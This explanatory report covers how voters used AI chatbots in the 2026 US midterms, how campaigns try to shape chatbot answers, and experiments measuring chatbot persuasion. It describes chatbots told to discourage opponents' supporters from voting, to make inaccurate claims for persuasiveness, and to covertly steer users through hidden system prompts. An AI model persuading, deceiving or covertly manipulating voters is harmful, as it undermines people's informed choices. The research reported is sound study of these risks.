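# Persuasion of voters by AI chatbots, and campaigns' attempts to shape what chatbots say

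## How voters use chatbots and how a chatbot forms a political answer

General-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. The company that makes and runs a chatbot is its provider. Each chatbot runs on a language model, a program that an AI company has trained on large amounts of text to produce text. In the 2026 midterm elections, American voters began to use chatbots in noticeable numbers to research candidates and ballot measures, and campaigns began trying to shape the answers. Whether the answers, or campaigns' efforts to influence them, can change votes depends first on how chatbots form answers and how many people read them.

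Take the case of Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles County who had dozens of local contests to decide in the 2026 primary. Taylor photographed the ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026), the first reply was a refusal. Taylor then narrowed the request, asking for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for help with strategic voting. This time the reply held links to voter guides, a description of each race and, for mayor, a recommendation. Taylor wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the top two places, and Claude's advice was to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman. (Pratt lost, and both Bass and Raman went on to the general election.)

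### From the question to the answer

Part of that answer came from the model's training, before Taylor typed anything. In training, software runs an enormous amount of text through a language model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts well how a text continues. The text includes a lot about an incumbent mayor but may include nothing about a first-time school board candidate. It also stops at a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff, so the model has no information about a candidate who entered the race last month. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) explains that the earliest chatbots relied only on their training text, so their answers about news became outdated almost immediately.

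Providers then train the model further on examples of good and bad replies, which affects how it responds more than what it knows. Taylor's refusal probably comes from this training, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all train their chatbots to avoid political answers that could expose a bias. Anthropic says it wants users to get balanced responses that "help them reach their own conclusions".

When a user asks a question, the provider's software places a system prompt before it, containing standing instructions that the user normally does not see. These instructions can set the tone, supply today's date, and specify when to search the web and how to treat political topics. A company that builds a chatbot on a provider's model can write its own system prompt. The model processes the prompt and the question together, so changing a few sentences in the prompt can alter every user's answers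 the same day, without new training.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a chatbot's behavior comes from its training or its system prompt. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in Morgantown, West Virginia, spent hours going over a midterm ballot with ChatGPT in September 2026. The chatbot had earlier refused to discuss politics with him, but this time it offered to "investigate candidates according to criteria you choose", while adding that it should not tell him how to vote. OpenAI may have retrained the model or rewritten its instructions, or Johnson may have phrased his question differently. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), which recounts the session, notes that AI companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or how they choose the sources an answer draws on.

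The user's wording also affects the answer. Taylor asked for progressive groups and got them. David Rand, who studies AI persuasion at Cornell University, used a chatbot to choose among school board candidates. He told a New York Times reporter, in the article that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, that these tools tend to mirror the user's biases and frame candidates from the voter's point of view. The researchers Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III are studying how election answers differ from one user to the next. They told Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, that it was too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias or accuracy.

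To answer a question about a current race, the chatbot also searches the web. The model writes a search query, a search engine returns a list of pages, and the software copies passages from some of them into the text the model uses to write its answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Training a new model takes months, but retrieval can make new material available much faster. In an experiment described by The New York Times, the research company Caucus AI found newly published Wikipedia content in a chatbot's answer after about 12 minutes.

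Several factors affect which pages a chatbot uses in its answer. A page must first rank in ordinary search results, according to WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026). Paywalled news articles rarely appear in answers even when they rank high, and local news appears more often than national news. Some large news organisations block the programs that collect pages for AI companies, which leaves more room for sites that don't. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, a newsletter article from May 2026, describes the gap this leaves and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to fill part of it through partnerships with the nonprofit Democracy Works for information on registration and polling places. Those agreements mainly cover voting procedure, so chatbots still depend largely on the open web for information about a candidate's merits.

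In the last step, the chatbot writes the answer, usually with links to the pages it used. Candidates with less public material get less detailed descriptions. When Adam Johnson asked about immigration in West Virginia's Senate race, ChatGPT listed several positions of the sitting senator, Shelley Moore Capito. For the challenger, Rachel Fetty Anderson, it wrote that less detailed material was available and that it had therefore not assigned her generic Democratic positions. This was careful, but it still left Capito with the fuller entry. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, expects the current tools to favour candidates who are vocal in the local press and on social media for this reason. Some voters use the links to check the answer, but a link does not guarantee that the chatbot has described the page fairly, and chatbots do give voters wrong answers.

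### Three routes of influence

If an answer favours a candidate, the push can have entered at different points in this chain, and different people are responsible for each.

A chatbot may argue for a side because its operator told it to. The operator may be a campaign, an advocacy group, a foreign state or a team of researchers. In experiments reported by The Spokesman-Review, researchers told chatbots to persuade people in the United States, Canada and Poland to support one of the two leading candidates in a national election. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* describes commercial campaign bots that imitate a candidate and text with thousands of potential voters at once. The provider of the underlying model can forbid such uses and cut off a customer. It can't cut off users of a model whose files are public, because anyone can download the files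 and run them on their own machines.

People can also influence a chatbot's answers without any access to the chatbot, because a neutral chatbot searches for material about a race and repeats what others have published. Marketers call doing this deliberately generative engine optimization (GEO) or answer engine optimization (AEO), after search engine optimization, the older practice of getting a website to the top of search results. Some efforts are small, such as the question-and-answer page that Dustin Lloyd, a candidate for Missouri's state legislature, added to a campaign site. Others are much larger. A pitch prepared for Mike Minogue, the Republican challenger to the governor of Massachusetts, proposed hundreds of policy pages and paid placements on websites that chatbots often cite, according to *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters report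 in The Jerusalem Post. Nobody fully controls what the chatbot finds and repeats. The campaign controls its own site, Wikipedia's editors and Reddit's users control theirs, the search engine ranks the results, and the chatbot's provider can exclude or prefer particular sites. Foreign influence operations can use the same methods as campaigns.

The provider can also tilt the answers, intentionally or not, through the text and ratings it uses in training or through the system prompt. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots, two of them overtly political, and describes a historical liberal lean that was sometimes deliberate. Only the provider can correct such a slant in its own chatbot, and both the slant and the correction reach all its users.

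Real answers mix these influences. There is no sign that anyone instructed Claude to campaign for Karen Bass. Taylor chose the kind of group to consult, the writers of the voter guides chose what to put in them, and Anthropic's training and instructions determined how readily Claude would go from describing a race to naming a choice. A rough way to separate the guides' influence from Anthropic's is to ask the same question with web search turned off. If the lean disappears, it came from the web pages. Otherwise it is in the model or its instructions, though it may originate in something a campaign published before the knowledge cutoff.

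### How many voters ask

Published figures for chatbot use in the United States range from 9% to more than 40%, mostly because they measure different things. Five surveys from 2026 give enough detail to compare. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) covers chatbot use in general, Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) covers politics, and Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) covers registered voters' plans for the midterms. Anchor Change commissioned its questions with the Rainey Center, a policy organisation. The latest numbers come from Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, which reports a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research.

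| Survey | Dates (2026) | Respondents | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 5,119 adults | Use chatbots to search for information of any kind | 42% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 5,119 adults | Use chatbots to get news | 13% |
| Verasight | 6–16 March | 1,000 adults | Never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics | about 56% |
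| Caucus AI | 5–10 May | 1,892 registered voters | Very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% |
| Anchor Change | May | Voters | Have ever used AI tools to learn about politics or make a decision as a voter | 9% |
| Labow (AP-NORC) | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Have used or plan to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue | 21% |
| Labow (AP-NORC) | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Have used or plan to use AI to decide whom to vote for | 10% |

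The 9% and 21% figures differ in what they count and when they were collected. The lower figure counts only past use and dates from May, when most voters had no reason yet to study a ballot. The higher one dates from a few weeks before the vote and includes people who only planned to use AI. Caucus AI's 15% covers only intentions to use chatbots, while AP-NORC asked about "AI", which some respondents may take to include the summaries above search results. Caucus AI's pollster recruited people through online advertisements and text messages, whereas AP-NORC drew on a standing panel chosen by probability sampling, so AP-NORC's figures are more likely to represent the whole electorate. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* gave an earlier range of 10 to 15% for use in learning about elections, which is broadly consistent with these figures.

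Cameron Hickey, chief executive of the National Conference on Citizenship, told Reuters in October that about 25% of eligible voters had asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote. That is close to AP-NORC's 21% for learning about a candidate or issue, and far above the 10% who would use AI to decide. Hickey's figure is better compared with the 21%, because voters can ask about a candidate without letting the answer decide their vote.

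Caucus AI also estimated that at least 16 million voters were getting election information from AI, The New York Times reported in July. That figure includes AI answers on search pages, but it is much lower than the roughly 55 million people the polls imply (21% of about 265 million adults in the country). The 16 million is a minimum from the summer, while the 55 million includes people who said they planned to use AI for this. Neither figure is a count of people who went on to vote.

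Pew found that 42% of US adults search for information with chatbots, as States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) correctly reports. NPR mistakenly gave the figure as a share of chatbot users, and a photo caption in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) repeats the error. Pew found that 49% of adults use chatbots at all, so about six in seven users search for information with them. The mistaken reading would mean that only a fifth of adults do. The 42% includes searches on any topic, such as recipes and homework, so it doesn't show how many voters consult chatbots about elections.

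The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports from a British survey that 32% of chatbot users used them to seek information relevant to their vote around the 2024 general election. These people made up 13% of eligible voters, so the reported share depends heavily on which population is counted.

All these figures leave out voters who get an AI answer without asking for one. Pew found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and 62% of Caucus AI's respondents expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates. This wider audience is probably large, but there is no reliable estimate of its size because, as Caucus AI concedes, nobody has established what share of political searches brings up a summary.

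In Caucus AI's poll, younger voters were more likely to expect to use a chatbot for this purpose (21% of those under 35, against 8% of those over 65), as were voters of colour (21%, against 12% of white voters). Caucus AI concludes that these groups include some of the most persuadable voters and that AI information could decide close races. Its poll gives some reason to doubt this, because only 9% of respondents who were undecided about the congressional vote expected to use a chatbot, compared with 15% of those already backing Democrats and 17% of those already backing Republicans.

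### What voters ask for

The voters NPR interviewed in October used chatbots to research down-ballot races that get little news coverage, make tables comparing candidates for governor, and check viral claims. Some had built tools to help other people look up their ballots. Among voters in the Rainey Center poll who had used or might use AI for political information, the top uses were summarizing news or political topics (44%) and fact-checking (43%). But 63% of Verasight's respondents were uncomfortable with the idea of a chatbot helping them pick a candidate.

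Research with a chatbot easily turns into advice on how to vote. Chris Johnson, a libertarian-minded Republican in Atlanta, asked ChatGPT which candidate in Georgia's primary was the most libertarian. It did not answer directly at first, but named Brad Raffensperger when Johnson told it to go by voting history. Taylor also got past a refusal by supplying a criterion. Robert Siebelink, a California Democrat facing 61 candidates for governor, uploaded his ballot, asked Claude which candidates matched his values, and finished in under half an hour. Rikki Powers of Baltimore estimated spending about 20 hours on research for the previous election and one hour for this one.

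Siebelink called it "the most informed voting that I have ever done". Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, suspects that voters who use chatbots can feel better informed than they are, since a chatbot may pick out facts that support the way they already lean. The best evidence is fairly reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute had 2,858 people rate true and false claims about political issues, research some of those issues with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rate the claims again. Belief in the true claims rose and belief in the false ones fell, by almost exactly the same amount with either tool. But the issues were immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines, and a chatbot can find far more material on the web about these than about a school board race.

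## Measuring how far one conversation with a chatbot moves a voter

Researchers measure a chatbot's power to persuade with randomized experiments. The treatment is a conversation with a chatbot whose system prompt tells it to argue for a candidate or a policy, and the outcome is how far the person's opinion moves. In almost all of this research, the chatbot openly argues for a side on an assigned topic.

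### The standard experiment

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) reports a typical experiment, run before the 2024 US presidential election, and similar ones in Canada, Poland and Massachusetts. Participants first rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They then picked the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them in a candidate and wrote a few sentences about it.

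Software randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump. The chatbot received the person's ratings and written answers, and instructions to be respectful and rely on facts. After three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes, participants rated the candidates again. The researchers asked for their ratings again more than a month later.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a clear difference between their second ratings must come from the conversations. A before-and-after comparison would be less reliable, because people's answers drift between ratings anyway. Many experiments therefore include a control group, whose members have a conversation without political persuasion. In the Massachusetts experiment, the control chatbot argued that cats are better than dogs.

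Suppose 200 voters average 40 on a scale where 0 means full support for candidate A and 100 means full support for candidate B. Half of them talk with a chatbot that argues for B, and they average 46 afterwards. The other half, the control group, talk about pets and average 41. The effect of the persuasion is 46 − 41 = 5 points. The raw rise of 6 points would overstate it, since the control group rose by 1 point without hearing any argument. In practice, researchers make this comparison with a regression that also adjusts for each person's starting rating, which makes the estimate more precise.

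Suppose another group talks with a chatbot that argues for A, and ends at 36. The gap between the two persuading chatbots is 46 − 36 = 10 points, twice the effect of either one. Lin and colleagues' main results for the three national elections are gaps of this kind. Roughly halving them gives an estimate of what one campaign's chatbot would do alone.

An average shift in points is also different from a share of votes. An average of 5 points could mean everybody moved by 5, or one person in ten moved by 50. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one of Nature's referees objected that a voter who goes from 100 to 98 still votes the same way, so the researchers also asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day.

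### Results from three elections and a ballot question

| Election | Participants | Gap between the two opposing chatbots (points out of 100) | Change in intended vote (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Polish president, first round, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

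The last column compares people who talked with the candidate's chatbot with people who talked with the opponent's. In Canada and Poland, some chatbots were restricted, for example by a ban on using facts. The table's figures for those countries cover only the unrestricted chatbots.

Each Canadian chatbot moved people about 5 points from their starting ratings towards its candidate (4.6 for Mark Carney, 5.2 for Pierre Poilievre). The Polish chatbots did the same for Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki. In the United States, intentions to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot, and intentions to vote for Trump rose by 1.4 percentage points after one with the pro-Trump chatbot.

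The American effect is probably smaller because voters had already made up their minds about two of the best-known people in politics. Results from Massachusetts fit this explanation. There, 501 people discussed Ballot Question 4, a proposal to legalize and regulate some psychedelic drugs. Among the 193 whose initial support lay between 20 and 80, those who heard the case for the measure ended 22.7 points above those who heard the case against it. Strong opponents who talked with the "yes" chatbot ended 14.8 points above opponents who had talked about cats and dogs. That last estimate is uncertain because it comes from only 99 people. Its 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) runs from 6 to 24 points, but even the lower end is larger than the gap between the chatbots for Harris and Trump.

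In the US experiment, the gap was also larger when chatbots discussed policy (about 3.8 points) than when they discussed a candidate's character (about 2 points).

Lin and colleagues also gave the US chatbots instructions about turnout. Each chatbot encouraged its own candidate's supporters to vote and tried to talk the other candidate's supporters out of voting, for example by telling them that a single vote would make no difference. Encouragement raised the stated likelihood of voting by 2.4 points among Harris supporters and 2.6 among Trump supporters. Discouragement had no detectable effect on either group.

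### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

In Canada and Poland, the researchers told some chatbots to argue without facts or evidence. With these chatbots, the gap between the opposing sides was 4.2 points instead of 10.0 in Canada, and 2.2 instead of 9.9 in Poland. Other chatbots in the Polish experiment still used facts but received no personal information about the participant, which made no significant difference.

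Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) examined such factors on a much larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in Science in December 2025. In three experiments, they had 19 language models argue with British adults about 707 political issues, such as housing and immigration. The preprint reports 76,977 responses, and some people took part in more than one conversation. Conversations averaged nine minutes, and the average chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points relative to a control group. The table shows how much each change to the chatbot added.

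| Change | Added persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025) instead of an older one (August 2024) | 3.5 |
| Software picks the most persuasive of several draft replies: models with public files | 2.3 |
| The same method: commercial models | 0.6 |
| Extra training on successful persuasive conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |
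| Instructions to give facts and evidence, instead of only "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

The first row represents model size. Bigger models were more persuasive, but the gain from each tenfold increase was modest. The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size and differ in their post-training, the work OpenAI did after the initial training. They differed in persuasiveness by more than the 3.2 points that the researchers' estimates predict for a hundredfold increase in computation. A provider can therefore make its chatbot noticeably more persuasive through an update whose contents it doesn't disclose.

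To choose among draft replies, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model whose files are public, from about 6 points to about 9, making it about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Campaigns and foreign states without much money could use the same method.

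Personalization, which many people fear most, contributed little. The researchers tried three methods: putting the participant's initial opinion and reasons into the prompt, training the model on personal data, and using personal data to choose the best draft reply. None added more than 1 point. Earlier evidence is mixed. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. But a survey of the research, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), describes an experiment in which GPT-4 matched human opponents without personal information and did significantly better than them when given some basic facts about the other person. The British experiments are much larger and cover many more issues, so their small positive effect is the better estimate. They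 don't measure the effect of all tailoring, however, because even a chatbot without a personal profile can respond to what the user types.

Conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word written message, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5. An earlier, smaller study by Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interaction.

### Why the more persuasive chatbots were less accurate

Giving people a lot of information worked best of the eight persuasion strategies in the British experiments. Techniques well regarded by campaigners, including moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than simply telling the chatbot to be persuasive. Moral reframing presents an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

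To find out why, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation, which they call information density. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, and fewer than 10 when given other instructions. Across all the conditions in the experiments, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

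An AI fact-checker, whose ratings closely matched those of professionals on a sample, judged 81% of the claims accurate. But accuracy fell when persuasiveness rose. Instructions to use facts lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one of the experiments. The newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims was also 12.5 points lower than that of the older, less persuasive version. The most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, with 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

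These results have two possible explanations. False claims might persuade people better than true ones, or a model trying to make many claims might run out of solid ones and continue with weaker ones. The evidence favours the second explanation. For a given number of claims, conversations with more false ones were no more persuasive. Telling one model to make information up also did not make it more persuasive, but that test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

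Lin and colleagues found that chatbots were less accurate when they argued for right-wing candidates. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 100, the chatbot for Trump scored 22.5 points below the chatbot for Harris. The chatbots for Poilievre in Canada and Nawrocki in Poland also scored lower than those for their opponents, by 2.9 and 6.3 points. In Massachusetts, where the question did not set two candidates against each other, the chatbots for the two sides were equally accurate. The researchers then had 12 other models write opening replies for Harris and Trump, and all of them were less accurate when they argued for Trump. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai attribute the pattern to imbalances in what the models "know".

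The scores came from a Perplexity model with web access, so its own bias could have produced the gap. To check this, the researchers showed 80 of its judgments to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans, who on average agreed with every one. However, in two published examples, the model gave 0 out of 100 to a passage praising Trump's integrity and to one praising Harris's transparency, partly because they were one-sided. Such scores reflect opinion as well as factual error. The chatbots for Trump were probably less accurate, but the true gap may be larger or smaller than 22.5 points.

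### Chatbots against human persuaders

An effect of 9 points is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person can do in the same situation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations. The 6,923 people they tried to persuade were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group talked with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

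Ordinary members of an online panel moved their partners by 4.7 points, and the AI models moved them by 8.2 points more. The researchers also held a four-round tournament among 1,154 people and hired the best 87, who moved their partners by 7.2 points. Nineteen professional canvassers moved theirs by 6.9. The most persuasive people were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved their partners by 8.3 points, still 4.6 points less than AI.

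Afterwards, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have written at any moment. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the increase was too small to rule out chance. AI led by 4.1 points in that round.

In the coached round, the researchers also tested whether AI persuades by supplying many claims quickly. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The researchers added an AI that wrote about as briefly as the debaters and waited about as long before answering. Unlike the unrestricted AI, it had no lead over the coached debaters; the difference was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Its conversations contained about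 12 factual claims, compared with 37 for the unrestricted AI. People also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only about half as much.

This is the best evidence so far that speed and volume give AI its advantage, because the researchers deliberately changed both while keeping the models and the strategy the same. It doesn't prove that factual claims are responsible, since a shorter reply also has less room for examples and answers to objections. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims predicted persuasion very well. But coaching raised the debaters' average by only 1.6 claims (54%), to fewer than five per conversation, and the slowed-down AI made about 12 and did no better. The debaters were therefore more persuasive per claim, so something other than quantity must have helped them.

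Accuracy again seemed to matter little to listeners. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could change what people did as well as what they said. Participants received a £1 bonus and talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. They could then give any part of the bonus to the charity. Compared with a control conversation, Claude increased donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by 7 pence. This makes it harder to argue that people merely change their survey answers to please the researchers, but giving away part of an unexpected £1 bonus is a much smaller decision than changing a vote.

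### Differences between Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok

Voters use chatbots from several providers, which may not be equally persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared models from four companies in two experiments with 19,145 people. The topics were a $15 federal minimum wage and letting immigrants who are in the country illegally pay the lower in-state rate for college tuition. The researchers counted how many people ended up on the chatbot's side, so their results are in percentage points of people, not points on an attitude scale.

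The table gives the results from November 2025, when every chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. The chatbot's plain instructions were only to persuade. The information instructions told it to use facts and evidence, in the style that worked best in the British experiments.

| Model | Both kinds of instructions (pp) | Plain instructions (pp) | Information instructions (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
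| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Claude came first and Grok last. An experiment in August 2025 with slightly older models also put Claude first on both topics, and Hackenburg and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.6 consistently the most persuasive of the models they used in 2026. The order in the middle is less certain, because the differences between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 are well within the margin of error. The ranking also depends on the instructions, as GPT-5 did better than Claude when given plain ones. All these models have since been succeeded by newer ones, so the ranking may no longer hold. The models almost never declined the task, and the only refusal in the November experiment was when Claude once declined to take a side.

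The results for GPT-5 count against the theory that information makes AI persuasive. Instructions to use facts cut its effect almost in half, though they made Claude and Grok more persuasive. Chen and colleagues had another AI model rate ten features of 4,790 conversations, and found that using named sources and numbers had no relation to how far people moved. Suggesting actions, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest relation. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may be more likely to suggest action to someone it has already won over. Still, the results suggest that the best strategy differs from one model to another, and that the British results, which come mostly from older models, don't apply to every chatbot.

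Chen and colleagues also compared chatbots directly with campaign advertising. News reports, including Petrova's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* (2025), had already said that chatbots often did better than television advertisements. For Lin and colleagues' study, that conclusion came from comparing their results with those of earlier advertising experiments, which had different participants and conditions. In the August 2025 experiment, Chen and colleagues instead randomly assigned people to a chatbot, an advertisement or an unrelated video. On immigration, the chatbots raised support for the policy by 20.3 percentage points and the advertisement by 13.5.

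The advertisement lasted only 30 to 60 seconds, however, while a typical chatbot conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot alone. An advertisement also reaches people who never asked to see it. The comparison shows that a conversation is more persuasive than one viewing of an advertisement, but a campaign would also need to know how many people each could reach for the same money.

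### How long the effect lasts

A conversation in the summer can change a vote in November only if some of its effect survives. In their US experiment, Lin and colleagues contacted participants again more than a month later, and 84% of them answered. The researchers then estimated how much of each person's immediate change was still there:

later change = b₀ + b₁ × immediate change + b₂ × starting rating

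Both changes are measured from the person's first rating. A b₁ of 1 would mean that the immediate change lasted in full, and 0 that none of it remained. The estimate was 0.34, meaning that about a third of the change remained. It fell to 0.25 when the researchers assumed that everyone who didn't answer had gone back to their original opinion.

This method is sensitive, but it loses part of the benefit of random assignment. Some people would have changed their rating whichever chatbot they talked with, and their later answers also count as persistence. A direct comparison of the two groups at the follow-up found no significant difference in candidate preference. The groups still differed by 3 percentage points in their intention to vote for Harris, but not for Trump.

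The British experiments give firmer support for an effect that lasts for weeks. In the 2025 series, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the 2026 series, five to ten months after the conversation, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. A conversation in the last weeks before an election could therefore still influence a vote, but a single conversation several months earlier would have very little effect by election day.

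### Paid volunteers in an artificial setting

The most common objection to these experiments is that the participants were paid volunteers who knew they were in a study. Payment alone can't explain the results, because the control groups worked under the same conditions. But it does make participants more attentive. The typical conversation in the 2026 experiments took 14 minutes, a long time to discuss a policy with a stranger. One of the Nature referees pointed out that people who join online panels may also be more open to such a conversation than other voters. AI's lead over human persuaders held in 45 of the 49 groups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, including groups by age and political views, but all of these people had chosen to take part.

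Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. The donations and the effects that lasted for months are evidence against this being the main explanation. Further evidence is that participants in the 2025 British experiments stayed for seven turns on average, although they could have left after two with full pay.

Accounts differ on whether participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Nature Asia reports that they did. According to the paper's supplement, participants in the US experiment heard beforehand that the AI was neutral, and learned only afterwards that it had instructions to persuade. The distinction matters because people who expect a partisan argument may resist it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports this effect in an experiment with ChatGPT.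 A chatbot that openly belongs to a campaign might therefore be less persuasive than those in Lin and colleagues' experiments.

The objection is strongest on attention, because the experiments measure what happens once a voter has agreed to spend about ten minutes on a political argument with a chatbot. Outside a study, voters can close the window, change the subject or never start, and only research in everyday conditions can show how much of the effect remains.

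## Estimating what chatbot persuasion could do to an election result

A chatbot that moves opinion by 5 points in an experiment will not move an election by 5 points. Most voters may never have a persuasive conversation with a chatbot, its effect may fade before they vote, and the other side is campaigning too. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Survey experiments pay people to receive the message, so they measure only whether people accept it. The researchers concluded that chatbots probably did not yet threaten elections much, because traditional campaign methods were far easier to scale up, but that the risk would grow as more people used chatbots.

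### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The best evidence on the first step comes from a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and other features of commercial services. They invited 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it, and 4,423 enrolled. For about four weeks, participants did small paid tasks on the platform, such as planning trips and checking political claims, so that they would get used to it and trust it.

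In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups. The topic was universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment from the government to everyone, whether or not they work. For 1,422 people, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot, through its system prompt, to argue against the person's existing view of UBI. It could do this only when the conversation already touched on a subject such as jobs, money or automation. It was limited to a sentence or two, at most once per conversation. Another 1,106 people used the same chatbot without this instruction. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, and then, in the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. Participants received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

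The researchers chose UBI to give covert persuasion a good chance of working, because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits into everyday conversations about work and money. They expected almost everyone in the covert group to see the chatbot mention UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then added an economic news story to every user's daily digest and put suggested questions about the economy on the home page for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen the chatbot mention UBI, and 44% had seen it clearly argue the side its instruction called for. The researchers estimate that reaching 60% without these changes would have taken 11 more weeks.

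The table compares the two kinds of persuasion. A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely people's answers are spread, and the ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes to UBI (SD) | 0.034 (−0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Change in support for a UBI of $1,500 a month (pp) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
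| Increase in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade (SD) | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Median length of the sentences about UBI, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

The covert effect on attitudes is barely statistically significant, and only in a one-sided test, which checks only for movement in the intended direction. The 1-point change in support is not distinguishable from zero, and it probably exaggerates the gap between the two methods. On the more precise attitude measure, the covert effect was about a tenth of the overt one. A tenth of 21 points is about 2 points, which is well within the confidence interval for the 1-point estimate. None of the seven weekly surveys during the experiment found a detectable effect, and there was no clear sign that the effect built up over time.

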